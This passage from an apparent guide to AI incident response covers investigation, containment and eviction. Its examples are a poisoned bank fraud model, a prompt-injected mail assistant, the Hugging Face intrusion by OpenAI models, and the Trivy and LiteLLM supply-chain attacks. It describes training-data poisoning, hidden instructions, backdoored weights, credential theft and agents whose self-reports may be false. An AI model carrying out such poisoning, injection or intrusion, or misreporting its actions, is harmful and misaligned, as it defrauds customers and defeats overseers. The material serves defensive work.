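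ANSSI's warning about remediating without investigating applies to this kind of mistake. The agency says the date of the breach is decisive in choosing which data to restore.

### What the repair team needs to know

The team needs to know how the attacker got in, how far the compromise extends and when it began. ANSSI gives investigators three questions for establishing the extent: how the attacker communicated during the attack, how they moved around the system, and what they left behind to keep their access.

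These questions about an intruder in a network also apply to models. The fraudsters communicated with the bank's model through the feedback form, and they may have reached any other model that learns from the same feedback. They left behind false labels, which enter every new training run until somebody removes them. The attacker who got the mail assistant to leak files communicated with it through an incoming message and could reach whatever the assistant's credentials could open. A hidden instruction may also remain in the assistant's long-term memory.

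ANSSI advises against concentrating on the entry point, because an old intrusion may have had several and a large organisation will probably always have at least one compromised device. It also finds that identifying the attackers rarely helps the repair. The bank can stop training on the false replies without knowing who sent them, but it needs to know when they began in order to choose a model version.

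An investigation can take weeks, but the first days usually produce some of the most useful facts. The bank should spend those days investigating before it does anything the fraudsters can see. It can pause retraining during that time, because they won't notice. If the bank closes their accounts on the first evening, they may open new ones that share no phone numbers or devices with the old, and the SOC will lose the pattern that connects the accounts.

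### What to copy, and in what order

Repair work can destroy evidence. Restarting a machine clears its memory, and cleaning a database removes the false records that would have shown when the attack began. Investigators therefore first copy whatever will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes such an order for AI systems. It starts with the running state and the context window (the text a language model processes when it answers), continues with logs and retrieval stores, and ends with model files and training records. The table adapts this order and adds credentials and the system prompt.

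| Evidence | How it gets lost | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and running sessions | Restart, or the end of a session | Snapshot of the machine, open conversations, the agent's saved notes |
| Credentials in use | Expiry or revocation | List of active keys and sessions, with their permissions |
| Logs | Retention limits, or deletion by an intruder | Copy on separate storage, including raw outputs and refused requests |
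| Retrieval index (the store a system searches for documents) | Routine updates | Snapshot of the index and the documents behind it |
| System prompt and settings | The next edit | Exact text, sampling settings, filters, list of tools |
| Model weights and version | Registry clean-up, or a supplier's update | The file and its hash, earlier versions, training checkpoints |
| Training snapshot | Data cleaning, or deletion for privacy | The data as the training run used it, with the code and package versions |

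An organisation's deletion schedule can change the order in which to save evidence. The bank's logs may last for months, but its model registry deletes a version every week, so the model files need saving first. Its scoring model keeps no conversations in memory, so there is little there to save.

Security guidance differs on whether to copy evidence or stop the attack first. CoSAI recommends copying the weights and the retrieval store before containment, while Microsoft puts containment ahead of investigation. The conflict matters only when a containment measure destroys evidence. The team can immediately disable the mail assistant's ability to send messages, because this leaves the evidence intact. Resetting its memory or purging its conversation history, which CoSAI also lists as containment measures, would destroy evidence, so the team can copy that data first.

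Each copy needs a hash and a record of who made it, when, from which system, and who has held it since. This record, the chain of custody, lets a court or an insurer check that nobody has altered the evidence. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) includes custody instructions and procedures for reproducing incidents among nine topics that a response policy should cover. The copies should be on storage that the attacker's stolen accounts can't access.

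Investigators can rarely copy everything, so they have to choose what to preserve. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces an AI system leaves, from planning to use. It does not put the development stages in order, because evidence of a crime at one stage may survive at another. Partly prepared training data, for example, can show whether a label was already wrong when it arrived or changed during processing. If a company rents its training hardware, the host's usage logs may show when a training run took place. A data supplier may still have the original of a file that the company has since altered.

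For organisations that train or evaluate agents, the US agencies' October practices also cover intermediate checkpoints and rejected tool calls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A rejected call can show what an agent was trying to do before it found a way that worked.

An organisation that rents a model can't copy all the evidence itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, logs and retrieval store, so it can look for a planted document. Only the model's supplier can check the weights and training data, and an outside regulator sees little more than questions and answers. All three could investigate competently and still reach different conclusions. Suppliers have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence, so the customer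 should ask the supplier on the first day to freeze the exact model version and keep the logs.

### Why the same prompt may give a different answer

Investigators of ordinary software repeat the input that caused a failure and watch the software fail again. This often doesn't work with a language model. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the system usually draws one at random. A different token early in an answer can lead to a different decision at the end. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the system always takes the most likely token, but small rounding differences between servers can still change which token is most likely.

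Other causes lie outside the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to retrieval stores that change, requests that a provider silently routes to another model, and updates that customers don't know about. An investigator who runs last week's prompt on the live system may therefore be testing a different system. The original output may be impossible to reproduce, which is why CoSAI wants raw outputs preserved. Failing to reproduce the fault is also weak evidence that the original report was wrong.

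### Reproducing a failure that happens 2 per cent of the time

What an investigator can reproduce is the rate of failure:

1. Rebuild the system in isolation from the preserved version, prompt, settings and retrieval index. Replace its tools with dummies, so that the test sends no real messages.
2. Define a failure in writing before the first run.
3. Run the same input n times, each in a new session with caching turned off, and save every output. A cached answer returned 100 times counts as one run.
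4. Change one thing, such as the model version or the suspicious message, and do another n runs.
5. Compare the two failure rates.

Suppose the mail assistant's new version sends a file to the wrong person in 2 per cent of runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is 0.98 to the power n.

| Runs | Failures expected | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 50 | 1 | 36% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% |
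| 149 | 3 | 5% |
| 400 | 8 | 0.03% |

If a prompt fails in 2 per cent of runs, an engineer who tries it 20 times will probably report that everything works. It takes 149 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

A single failure proves that the fault exists, but it doesn't show that the new version introduced it. Suppose the team runs both versions 200 times and sees four failures in the new one and none in the old. If the versions were equally faulty, all four failures would occur in the new one by chance about 6 per cent of the time. With five failures against none, the figure is about 3 per cent, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the new version's true failure rate is 2 per cent, 400 runs will produce at least five failures about nine times in ten, so the team should plan on about 400 runs of each version.

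That is enough only if the old version almost never fails. If the old version fails in 1 per cent of runs, the team needs about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of telling them apart. That many runs is easy for a short prompt but may be impractical for an agent that works for hours on each task.

The bank's task is easier because its scoring model has no randomness. The same version always gives a payment record the same score, so one run per payment is enough.

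### Attack or malfunction?

Once the team can reproduce the fault, it can look for the cause. Brennen reports that 95 per cent of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 were unintentional. However, those cases came from public media, which are more likely to report a biased model than a quiet theft, and they predate the widespread use of agents. The figure is a reason to consider causes other than an attack, but it is too weak to establish the cause of any particular incident.

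Three tests help separate attacks from malfunctions.

| Test | Suggests an attack | Suggests a malfunction | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have changed what? | An unexplained change to data, prompt or weights | Every change has an owner and a reason | Everyone may contribute data, or an intruder used an employee's password |
| Does the fault follow a trigger? | It needs a particular phrase, sender or payment type, and somebody gains from it | It affects unrelated inputs | Ordinary bugs have triggers too, and crude poisoning may have none |
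| Does the fault follow a version? | It starts with a version that outsiders could influence | It starts with a known code change, or old versions fail equally on new data | Old versions are gone, or several things changed at once |

In the trigger test, the team deletes the suspicious sentence from the message, repeats the runs and checks whether the failure rate falls. Finding an unknown trigger is much harder, because the team has to guess what to remove. The version test also helps locate the fault. If the old and new weights both fail with today's system prompt and neither fails with last month's, the cause is probably in the prompt.

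These tests are more useful if the team already knows how the system normally fails. Saul (2026) advises organisations to record in advance how each system degrades, what its drift looks like, and where a compromise could pass for normal behaviour. Even then, the tests may not identify a single cause. Microsoft notes that training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and a user's context can combine to cause a failure. An attacker may also exploit an honest mistake, in which case "attack" and "mistake" are both correct labels.

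### Dating the poisoning to week 5

The bank runs the access test first because it is the quickest. All eight versions in the registry pass the signature and provenance checks, which leaves the feedback form as the remaining possibility. Every customer can use that form, so the test can't distinguish fraudsters from confused customers.

For the trigger test, the ML team compares scores on confirmed frauds of many kinds. Version 10 does about as well as version 3, except on one type of payment made only 4,000 times a day. Somebody clearly benefits from that gap, but a change in how honest customers use this type of payment could also have led the model to score it as less suspicious.

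The team uses the version test to find the date. Fraud analysts assemble 400 confirmed frauds of the affected type, and the team scores them with each surviving model version. The team also counts how many replies in the new feedback that went into each version came from accounts less than 60 days old.

| Version | Confirmations among new accounts' replies | Frauds flagged, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
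| 3 | 241 of 300 (80%) | 372 |
| 4 | 238 of 300 (79%) | 371 |
| 5 | 440 of 500 (88%) | 352 |
| 6 | 441 of 500 (88%) | 331 |
| 7 | 439 of 500 (88%) | 305 |
| 10 | 442 of 500 (88%) | 248 |

Both columns change at version 5. The claims pointed to week 7 because the early versions missed only a few more frauds than usual, and cardholders took weeks to report them.

The table shows that the two changes coincided, but the team still has to show that one caused the other. By now the SOC has linked 35 accounts through shared devices and phone numbers. The data engineer retrains version 5 on the same data without replies from those accounts, and the retrained model flags 370 of the 400 frauds, about as many as version 4. Training involves some randomness, so the engineer repeats it several times and gets between 368 and 373. The replies from those accounts therefore caused the drop. Many of the replies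 also confirm payments the bank knows were fraudulent, so a change in habits can't explain them.

On the fourth day, the bank moves the start date from week 7 to week 5 and marks versions 3 and 4 as clean. But the fraudsters might have tested the method earlier with five or ten replies, too few to show in the table, so the SOC searches the older feedback for the 35 accounts and any others that used the same devices.

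### The investigation at Hugging Face

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, offers a readiness check of nine questions drawn from the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face. SANS doesn't name the victim, but it refers readers to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which does.

The first delay came before the investigation began. According to the SANS Institute, alerts fired over a weekend at too low a severity, and nobody on call was paged. Hugging Face doesn't describe this lapse in its July 16 disclosure, but the fixes it lists include paging a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

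Hugging Face confirms that its team first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models for analysis. The requests included large amounts of real attack commands, and the providers' safety guardrails blocked them because the guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

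The company recommends vetting such a model and having it ready before an incident. According to the SANS Institute, the company's own team trusted GLM-5.2 with its most sensitive evidence without having checked the model for hidden behaviour. CoSAI suggests running AI analysis tools in an isolated environment.

The evidence was also hard to interpret. The log held more than 17,000 events. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, writes for the SANS Institute that the agents' monologues cluttered the record. He adds that responders couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images instead of working out what each file was.

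Lee concludes that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. This is reasonable for servers if the organisation has images it knows to be clean, but it works poorly for the bank, which can't tell a clean model version from a poisoned one until it has worked out when the attack happened.

Hugging Face reports that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* says the timeline took about a day, compared with three or four in the past. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison, and the SANS Institute sells courses in these skills, but both suggest that the refusals deprived the team of a valuable tool.

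One of the nine questions is whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only report finding no evidence of tampering. In its disclosure, Hugging Face said it had verified that its software packages and container images were clean. For public models and datasets, it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering, a weaker statement that depends on how thoroughly someone looked.

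The team also responded without knowing who was responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have compromised credentials revoked and learned that they already had been. ANSSI advises against waiting for attribution, and that approach worked well here.

### What a model's own account is worth

Investigators can question an AI agent after an incident, but its answers are weak evidence. If they ask the mail assistant why it forwarded a file, it writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and it may give a different reason if asked again. It might offer an explanation even if a thief had forwarded the file using the assistant's credentials.

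Reasoning that an agent wrote while it was working is more useful, because it dates from the event and wasn't written to answer anyone's question. It may still misstate why the agent acted, so it is mainly useful for suggesting where to look, and harmless-looking reasoning doesn't rule out an attack. If the assistant's reasoning mentions an instruction to forward all contracts, the investigator can search the mailbox for that instruction. Finding it in a stranger's message is strong evidence of prompt injection.

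An opinion piece in TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim and relying instead on logs from the systems it acted on. This is sound because an agent usually can't edit those logs, such as a mail server's record of the messages it sent.

Summaries of the evidence written by a model also need checking. National Law Review reports that the October practices call for humans to verify key facts and for cross-checks by models from a different family than the one under investigation. A model from another family is less likely to share the investigated model's blind spots, but both can misread the same misleading log. A person should therefore check the original record behind each fact used to decide what to restore or whom to blame.

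## Containing the attack and regaining the trusted core

While the investigators spend four days working out when the poisoning happened, version 10 answers another 4 million requests. The bank has to limit the damage in the meantime (containment) without alerting the fraudsters. If the fraudsters had also got into the systems that build and install its models, the bank would have to take those systems back (eviction) before it repaired anything else.

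### Buying time and taking back control

ANSSI's containment measures give the defenders time. Eviction is the step meant to remove the attacker permanently, at least from the trusted core that the defenders use to administer everything else.

Disabling a stolen account contains the attacker who was using it. If the attacker can also create accounts, they will make another, and only eviction removes that ability. The same action can serve as containment or eviction, so it helps to ask whether the attacker could undo it.

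ANSSI treats eviction as central because defenders need a safe place to work from. They use the core to reinstall machines, set new passwords and search for remaining footholds, so an attacker who still controls it can read the new passwords and reverse the repairs. With one working credential, the attacker can undo weeks of work in a few minutes. ANSSI compares the resulting cycle to guerrilla warfare and says that defenders never win it, because their teams become exhausted and demoralised while the attacker spends almost no effort. After a failed eviction, defenders have to start again from containment.

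### What each containment measure costs

Responders have more ways to contain an attack on an AI system than one on a server, because they can restrict the model, its data, its tools and its users separately.

| Measure | What it stops | What it breaks | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Model extraction, bulk theft, runaway agents | Work of honest heavy users | Little |
| Blocked accounts | Access by known attackers | Access for customers blocked by mistake | Links between accounts, if attackers open new ones |
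| Disabled tools | An agent's ability to send, delete or pay | Tasks that need those tools | Little, if the team logs refused calls |
| Revoked tokens | Use of stolen credentials | Every program that shares the token | The list of active sessions |
| Frozen retraining | New poisoned data reaching a model | The model's adjustment to new habits | None |
| Pinned model version | Unreviewed updates | Delivery of the supplier's fixes | None |
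| Quarantined index | Planted documents reaching the model | Answers that rely on those documents | Little, if the team keeps a copy |
| Simpler model or manual work | Harm from the suspect model | Accuracy, speed or both | Little, if the team keeps the suspect model |
| Full shutdown | Everything the system itself does | The whole service | Memory and running sessions |

Freezing retraining costs the bank the least of these measures, and the fraudsters can't see it. Pinning, which sets the exact version a system loads, costs only slightly more, but pinning version 10 also keeps its flaw in use.

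Rate limits help only when the harm depends on volume. They slow model extraction, but a mail assistant can leak a company's files in a single message. CoSAI also suggests lowering the temperature of a basic language model, checking its inputs and filtering its content. A lower temperature helps if the harmful answer is rare. But if a hidden instruction has made that answer the most likely one, the model will give it almost every time at a temperature of zero.

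A full shutdown can destroy evidence because it wipes a machine's memory. Portland State University's course page *Incident Response* calls destroying evidence to stop the damage the most common mistake in incident response. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause damage, for example if it has moved 300 of 500 customer records to a new database. The abstract of Saul's talk in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) lists stopping an agent mid-task among the harder containment decisions, along with isolating a document store that other systems depend on.

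Containment also protects what the defenders will need later. ANSSI's examples include disconnecting backups from the network. The bank should therefore copy versions 3 to 10 out of the registry on the first evening, before it knows which are clean.

### Why isolating one machine does not contain an agent

Disconnecting the server that runs an AI assistant may not stop an attack, although disconnection is the usual response to an infected computer. In the case of the leaking mail assistant, the hidden instruction may already have led the assistant to create a rule on the mail server that forwards every new message to the attacker, and that rule would keep working. If the attacker has copied the assistant's token (a string of characters that proves its identity to other services), they can use it from their own computer. The assistant may also have started jobs on other machines. If a supplier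 hosts the assistant, the company has no server to disconnect.

Participants in NIST's May workshop raised the same problem, according to ExecutiveGov, and wanted containment to follow an agent's authorisations, meaning what each service allows it to do. For the mail assistant, this takes four steps:

1. The SOC disables the assistant's identity at the identity provider, the system that checks who is logging in, so that it can't obtain new tokens.
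2. It revokes the existing tokens at the mail server, the file store and every other service that accepts them.
3. The ML team stops any scheduled jobs and other agents that the assistant started.
4. Both teams look for changes that work without the assistant, such as forwarding rules, shared links and new accounts.

Revocation may not take effect immediately. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a revoked token with an hour left can keep working until it expires. In that case, the SOC has to block the assistant's identity at the service itself.

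All this is much harder if nobody knows which service accounts, API keys and tokens the assistant uses. Security teams call these non-human identities. Saul recommends cataloguing them for each AI system before an incident, including tokens that let one program act for another. The opinion piece in TechRadar also recommends giving every agent its own narrow, short-lived credential that the organisation can revoke. This is good advice, because an assistant that borrows an employee's account can't be cut off without locking out the employee, and the logs may not distinguish between the two.

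A leak is also harder to contain when the exposed keys belong to someone else. In October 2026 the coding service OpenCode told some customers that it had exposed their keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lebanon24 reports that 1.4 per cent of users were affected and that some found unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 from a single night. Only the account holder could revoke a key, through the provider that issued it, and the account holder might not have known about the leak. An agent's operator therefore needs a way to reach the owner of every key the agent holds.

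### A containment plan written before deployment

It can take weeks to work out why an AI system has gone wrong. Brennen therefore argues that before deployment, every system needs a short-term containment plan for those weeks. The plan is useful even if there is no attacker, because the organisation has to do something with a faulty model while it looks for the fault.

Saul suggests that such a plan should state what the organisation can isolate without breaking production and what harm would result from doing nothing. The bank's plan could fit on one page.

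| Situation | What the bank does | Cost | Longest acceptable time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any suspicion | Freezes retraining and deletions, pins the current version | Scores slowly fall behind customers' habits | Several weeks |
| Faulty scores, extent unknown | Also applies the fixed rules to every payment | More honest payments held up | Three days |
| Faulty scores for one type of payment | Applies the rules to that type only and reviews its largest payments | Staff for a review desk | Two weeks |
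| Scores unusable | Relies on the fixed rules alone | Much more fraud | Three days |

The last column sets limits so that somebody reviews the decision before a temporary measure becomes permanent. If the bank reaches a limit without a better option, the crisis unit has to extend the limit or choose another measure.

On the first evening, the second row applies to the bank. It keeps version 10, because a model with a blind spot still catches more fraud than the rules do, and stops a payment if either the model or the rules flag it. By the middle of week 11, the trigger test has narrowed the problem to a type of payment that customers make 4,000 times a day, so the third row applies. Reviewing all 4,000 at two minutes each would take about 133 hours a day. Five people working eight-hour shifts can review the largest 1,200 and leave the rest to the rules.

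Without a plan, the bank would probably have argued about whether to leave version 10 alone or switch it off. Only 0.4 per cent of payments need different treatment, and the payment software can apply that treatment only if someone has built and tested it in advance.

### Watching the attacker or cutting them off

Attackers may notice a containment measure and react to it. When there is no imminent threat of serious harm, ANSSI considers it prudent to monitor the routes an attacker is known to use instead of hastily closing them. An attacker who loses one route will look for another, which the defenders may not find. Brennen calls the choice between monitoring and blocking an attacker "surveillance" versus "interdiction" and wants the organisation's response policy to cover it.

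Watching an attacker is reasonable only while the attacker can't do irreversible harm and the defenders are learning something they couldn't get from existing logs. The leaking mail assistant fails the first condition, since nobody can recall a file once a stranger has it. The company should immediately cut off the assistant's ability to send mail, even if investigators want to see where the next file goes.

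The bank can keep watching the fraudsters because it can contain them without their noticing. The feedback form still accepts replies and shows customers a thank-you message, but the replies now go into a separate store that no training run uses. The bank also delays some of the fraudsters' payments for review, which is unlikely to alarm them because banks delay payments for many reasons. Some fraud still gets past the rules and the review desk each day the bank watches, but watching lets the SOC see which accounts share devices, and it links 35 of them before the bank closes any.

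Automated attackers leave defenders less time to watch before containing the attack. SANS describes an attack, apparently the one on Hugging Face, in which an agent issued about 20,000 commands and went from first reconnaissance to a full attack in four days. A team that spent a weekend watching would have used up half of that time. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react.

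An organisation that runs capable agents therefore has to make some of these decisions in advance. The US agencies' October practices call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that have broken or been tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Including the monitors is sensible because a team relies on them to see what an agent is doing. Before restarting the agents, the operator should check that the monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work.

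### What belongs to the trusted core of an AI system

ANSSI developed the idea of a trusted core for ordinary networks, where it mainly means the directory of users, the administrators' workstations and the servers that manage other servers. An AI system has additional components with similar power. A component belongs in the core if whoever controls it can choose what the other components run or who may change them.

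| System | What an attacker who controls it can do |
|---|---|
| Identity provider | Create accounts and give them any permission |
| Pipeline credentials | Start training runs, change data and publish models |
| Build system | Insert code into whatever it builds and read the secrets it uses |
| Model registry | Replace the version that the servers load |
| Signing keys | Make a malicious model pass the signature check |
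| Orchestration | Give agents new instructions and tools, and read their keys |

Orchestration software starts models and agents, passes requests between them and often stores their credentials. Companies can easily overlook it because they tend to install it like any other software package.

One could argue that the model belongs in the core too, because the business depends on it and the attackers wanted to change it. The model also influences its successors, because the bank gets feedback on the payments that the model flags. A blind spot in version 10 therefore reduces the feedback available for version 11.

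But the fraud model's importance doesn't give it control over anything else. The bank can replace a bad model from the registry as long as the core is sound, but an attacker who controls the registry can install a bad one. The influence on version 11 passes through the training data, and the bank can cut it off by freezing the pipeline. Treating the model as part of the core would also lead the bank to repair the model first, and an attacker who broke into the registry could undo that repair within minutes.

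The argument for including an AI system in the trusted core is much stronger when the system is an agent with administrative powers, such as a coding agent that can approve changes to the build system. Such an agent chooses what other systems run, so its weights, instructions and memory belong in the core, along with everything it reads, which may include messages from strangers. ANSSI advises keeping the core as small as possible, so removing the agent's administrative permissions is better than trying to protect all of that. During an eviction, people should do the administrative work.

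ANSSI also warns against filling the core with security tools. Each tool needs its own administration, and a tool administered from outside the core gives attackers a way in. A security scanner that runs inside a build system and can read the system's secrets creates the same risk.

### Why secrets have to change together

If a security team starts by replacing (or "rotating") passwords, keys and tokens while malware is still running on the build server, the malware can read each new secret as soon as the server receives it. The replacement also shows the attacker that the team knows about the break-in.

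Rotating secrets one at a time fails if any old credential can still read the organisation's secret store, because the attacker can use it to collect the replacements. Finding every credential is also difficult. If a company has 200 credentials and its staff have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is only about 13 per cent. Where possible, the team should therefore have each issuer reject all credentials it issued before a certain time, instead of working through a list.

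The compromise of Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source security scanner, is a recent example of a failed eviction. The company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build automation in late February 2026 and took a privileged token. The Trivy team rotated its credentials on March 1 but missed some. On March 19, the attackers used their remaining access to publish an infected version of the scanner and redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of a related tool to malicious code. The team contained that attack in about three hours. On March 22, the attackers published two more infected versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

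The security company ARMO adds that the team hadn't replaced all the credentials at the same time, so the attackers may have seen the new tokens. According to a statement quoted in Briefly's *Aqua's Trivy Vulnerability Scanner Hit by Supply Chain Attack*, the rotation took a few days. It isn't clear whether the attackers collected new secrets during those days or kept an old one that the team had missed. They got back in twice within a month, as one would expect from ANSSI's account of failed evictions.

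Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products. It built these products in a separate environment, with different secrets and signing systems, and reviewed open-source releases before adding them to the products. An organisation with several AI systems could limit the damage from an attack in the same way, by ensuring that one pipeline's credentials don't give access to all the others.

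ANSSI recommends preparing for days or weeks and then switching abruptly, within a few hours. For an AI pipeline, the order could be:

1. Build the new core on clean machines while the old one is still running. List the human and non-human identities that will need access, and prepare their new credentials without putting them on any old machine.
2. At the chosen time, stop all training jobs, releases and agents.
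3. Disable the old administrators' accounts, end every session and revoke all old credentials together, including those that can issue others.
4. Activate the new identity provider and give out new credentials only to machines in the new core.
5. Replace the signing keys and make the servers reject the old ones. Sign again only those model versions that the team has checked.
6. Reopen the build system, then the registry, and finally orchestration, with the fewest permissions that will work.
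7. Raise an alert whenever anyone tries to use an old credential.

If a thief is running up charges on a stolen key or copying customers' data with it, the team should revoke the key at once, without waiting for the switch. This is a containment step, and the attacker may obtain the replacement key too, so the team should change it again during the switch.

Cleaning the old core without building a new one is quicker, but ANSSI recommends it only when the defenders are highly confident that they have found every foothold. Rebuilding everything from nothing changes the directory identifiers that file and mailbox permissions depend on. Correcting those permissions everywhere can be very difficult, even though a full rebuild seems safer. Even a well-prepared switch causes faults for weeks, for example in scripts that still contain an old password, so administrators need time set aside to fix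 them.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The Trivy attackers also compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program call models from many companies. It had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog. LiteLLM sits between a company's applications and the models they use, so it often has access to the keys for all of those models. This makes it a good example of orchestration that belongs in the trusted core.

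In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the chief executive and chief technology officer of the company behind LiteLLM, explain how they believe the attack happened. The company's build system always used the latest version of Trivy to scan for security problems. Trivy shared an environment with the rest of the pipeline, including long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so an infected copy could read those credentials. The attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

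| Time (UTC) | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| March 24, 10:39 | Attackers publish version 1.82.7 | Attack |
| 10:52 | They publish version 1.82.8 | Attack |
| 11:48 | FutureSearch, a company using the package, discovers the malware | Detection |
| 12:44 | Attackers disrupt the public discussion of the problem | Attack |
| About 13:11 | PyPI, the public store of Python packages, blocks downloads | Containment |
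| By 16:00 | PyPI and the maintainers delete both versions | Containment |
| By March 27 | Maintainers replace keys and accounts and pause releases | Eviction, with releases paused for containment |
| March 30 | They publish version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline | Reconstruction |

Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* gives the times of the second release, the discovery and the disruption. The malware was discovered by accident, because a fault in it kept starting new processes until FutureSearch's machine crashed. Without that fault, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

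The sources differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more convincing because its report puts LiteLLM's normal rate at 15 to 20 million installations a week. That is at most about 2,000 a minute, so 40 minutes would normally have produced no more than 80,000. Customers who check their logs only for the shorter period could miss an affected installation. The maintainers' own advice is safer because it covers installations until 16:00.

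PyPI had no reason to delay blocking the package in order to watch the attackers. Each minute of delay meant nearly 800 more downloads, and the malware was already sending stolen credentials to an outside server. The block also stopped people from installing clean versions of the package, but that was a minor disruption by comparison. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that PyPI lifted the block that evening, once the malicious versions were gone.

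The response was difficult because the attackers controlled a maintainer's account. FutureSearch noted at 13:03 that the account had closed the public report of the problem as "not planned", while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. A crisis unit should therefore have a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the systems it is trying to recover.

The maintainers had to take back their release process because blocking the downloads didn't remove the attackers' ability to publish. Dholakia and Jaff report that they replaced the keys for PyPI, GitHub and Docker and the maintainers' accounts, and began to separate testing, security scans and publishing. They don't say when they changed each key, so it's unclear whether they changed them together. Pausing releases gave the maintainers time to check before anything else reached customers.

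They also started moving to short-lived publishing credentials. PyPI recommends these because a thief can use a long-lived token long after stealing it. Short-lived credentials would probably have helped, since the infected Trivy release came out five days before the LiteLLM attack. They wouldn't stop malware that runs during a release and uses the credential immediately, so separating the scanner from the publishing step is just as important.

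Each customer who had installed the malware then had their own incident. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written summary, also mentions 434,000 affected software pipelines, but that figure needs confirmation. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image pinned its package versions.

LiteLLM told affected users to rotate all their secrets and then look for a malicious file. This order is risky because Python runs files of this kind whenever it starts, so new secrets on the same machine could be stolen too. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing that version was enough to trigger the theft, even if no program used the package. An affected customer should disconnect the machine, copy the evidence, and create the new secrets on a clean machine.

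### Containment and eviction at the bank

The bank's fraudsters have no publishing keys or administrator accounts. The SOC checks this by comparing recent administrator logins and registry changes with the staff's own records, and finds nothing unexplained. The bank has no attacker to remove from the core, so it can skip the switch to a new core. A French white paper leaves eviction out of its steps for AI systems, which is adequate for the bank but would have been poor advice for LiteLLM.

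Once the SOC has finished searching older feedback for related accounts, the bank closes the 35 accounts and any others it has found, all within the same hour. Closing them one at a time would give the fraudsters time to work out how the bank was identifying them. This only contains the attack, because the fraudsters can open new accounts next week. Disconnecting the feedback form from the training data does more, because any false replies they still send can no longer change a model.

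If the attackers had stolen an engineer's password and edited the feedback store directly, they could also have created tokens for themselves, so changing that one password would achieve little. The bank would spend three days preparing a clean build server, new laptops for administrators and new credentials, while retraining stayed frozen. At 10 p.m. on the fourth day, it would stop the pipeline, end every session and revoke the old credentials, all at once. By 2 a.m., it would be using a new identity provider and signing key, and the registry would be open in read-only mode.

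Payments would continue throughout, because the scoring servers had already loaded version 10 into memory. A server that restarted during the night would find no model with a valid new signature and would use the fixed rules. The bank could safely remove the false data and install a clean version only after the switch, because until then the thief could have put the poisoned version back.

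## Removing what the attacker left in data, models and memory

After closing the fraudsters' accounts, the bank still has the false confirmations in its feedback store and the six versions of the fraud model trained on them. Dealing with these is called eradication, which ANSSI defines as finding and neutralising any hold the attacker still has, or could regain, on the systems around the trusted core, and adding controls to prevent a return.

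ANSSI doesn't expect eradication to be complete. An attacker can leave footholds in so many places that nobody can be certain of finding them all, and teams that try to clean everything often run out of resources and give up. The agency recommends concentrating on the most sensitive systems, accepting less certainty elsewhere and watching for the attacker's attempts to return. A model is hard to clean even when the team concentrates on it, because the team may not be able to tell what the attacker changed.

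### Why a file is easier to remove than a learned behaviour

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two ways an attacker can tamper with a model. The first is to hide malicious code in the model file, so that it runs when a computer loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code, and a team that finds it can delete the file and load a clean copy. The second is to train a hidden behaviour into the weights. A malware scanner can't detect this behaviour because the file contains only numbers, like any other model file.

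Training spreads what a model learns over many weights. In week 5, the bank's pipeline adjusted the same weights to fit the fraudsters' 200 false confirmations and about 20,000 honest replies. An engineer therefore can't reset the weights that the false confirmations changed without also changing how the model treats honest customers.

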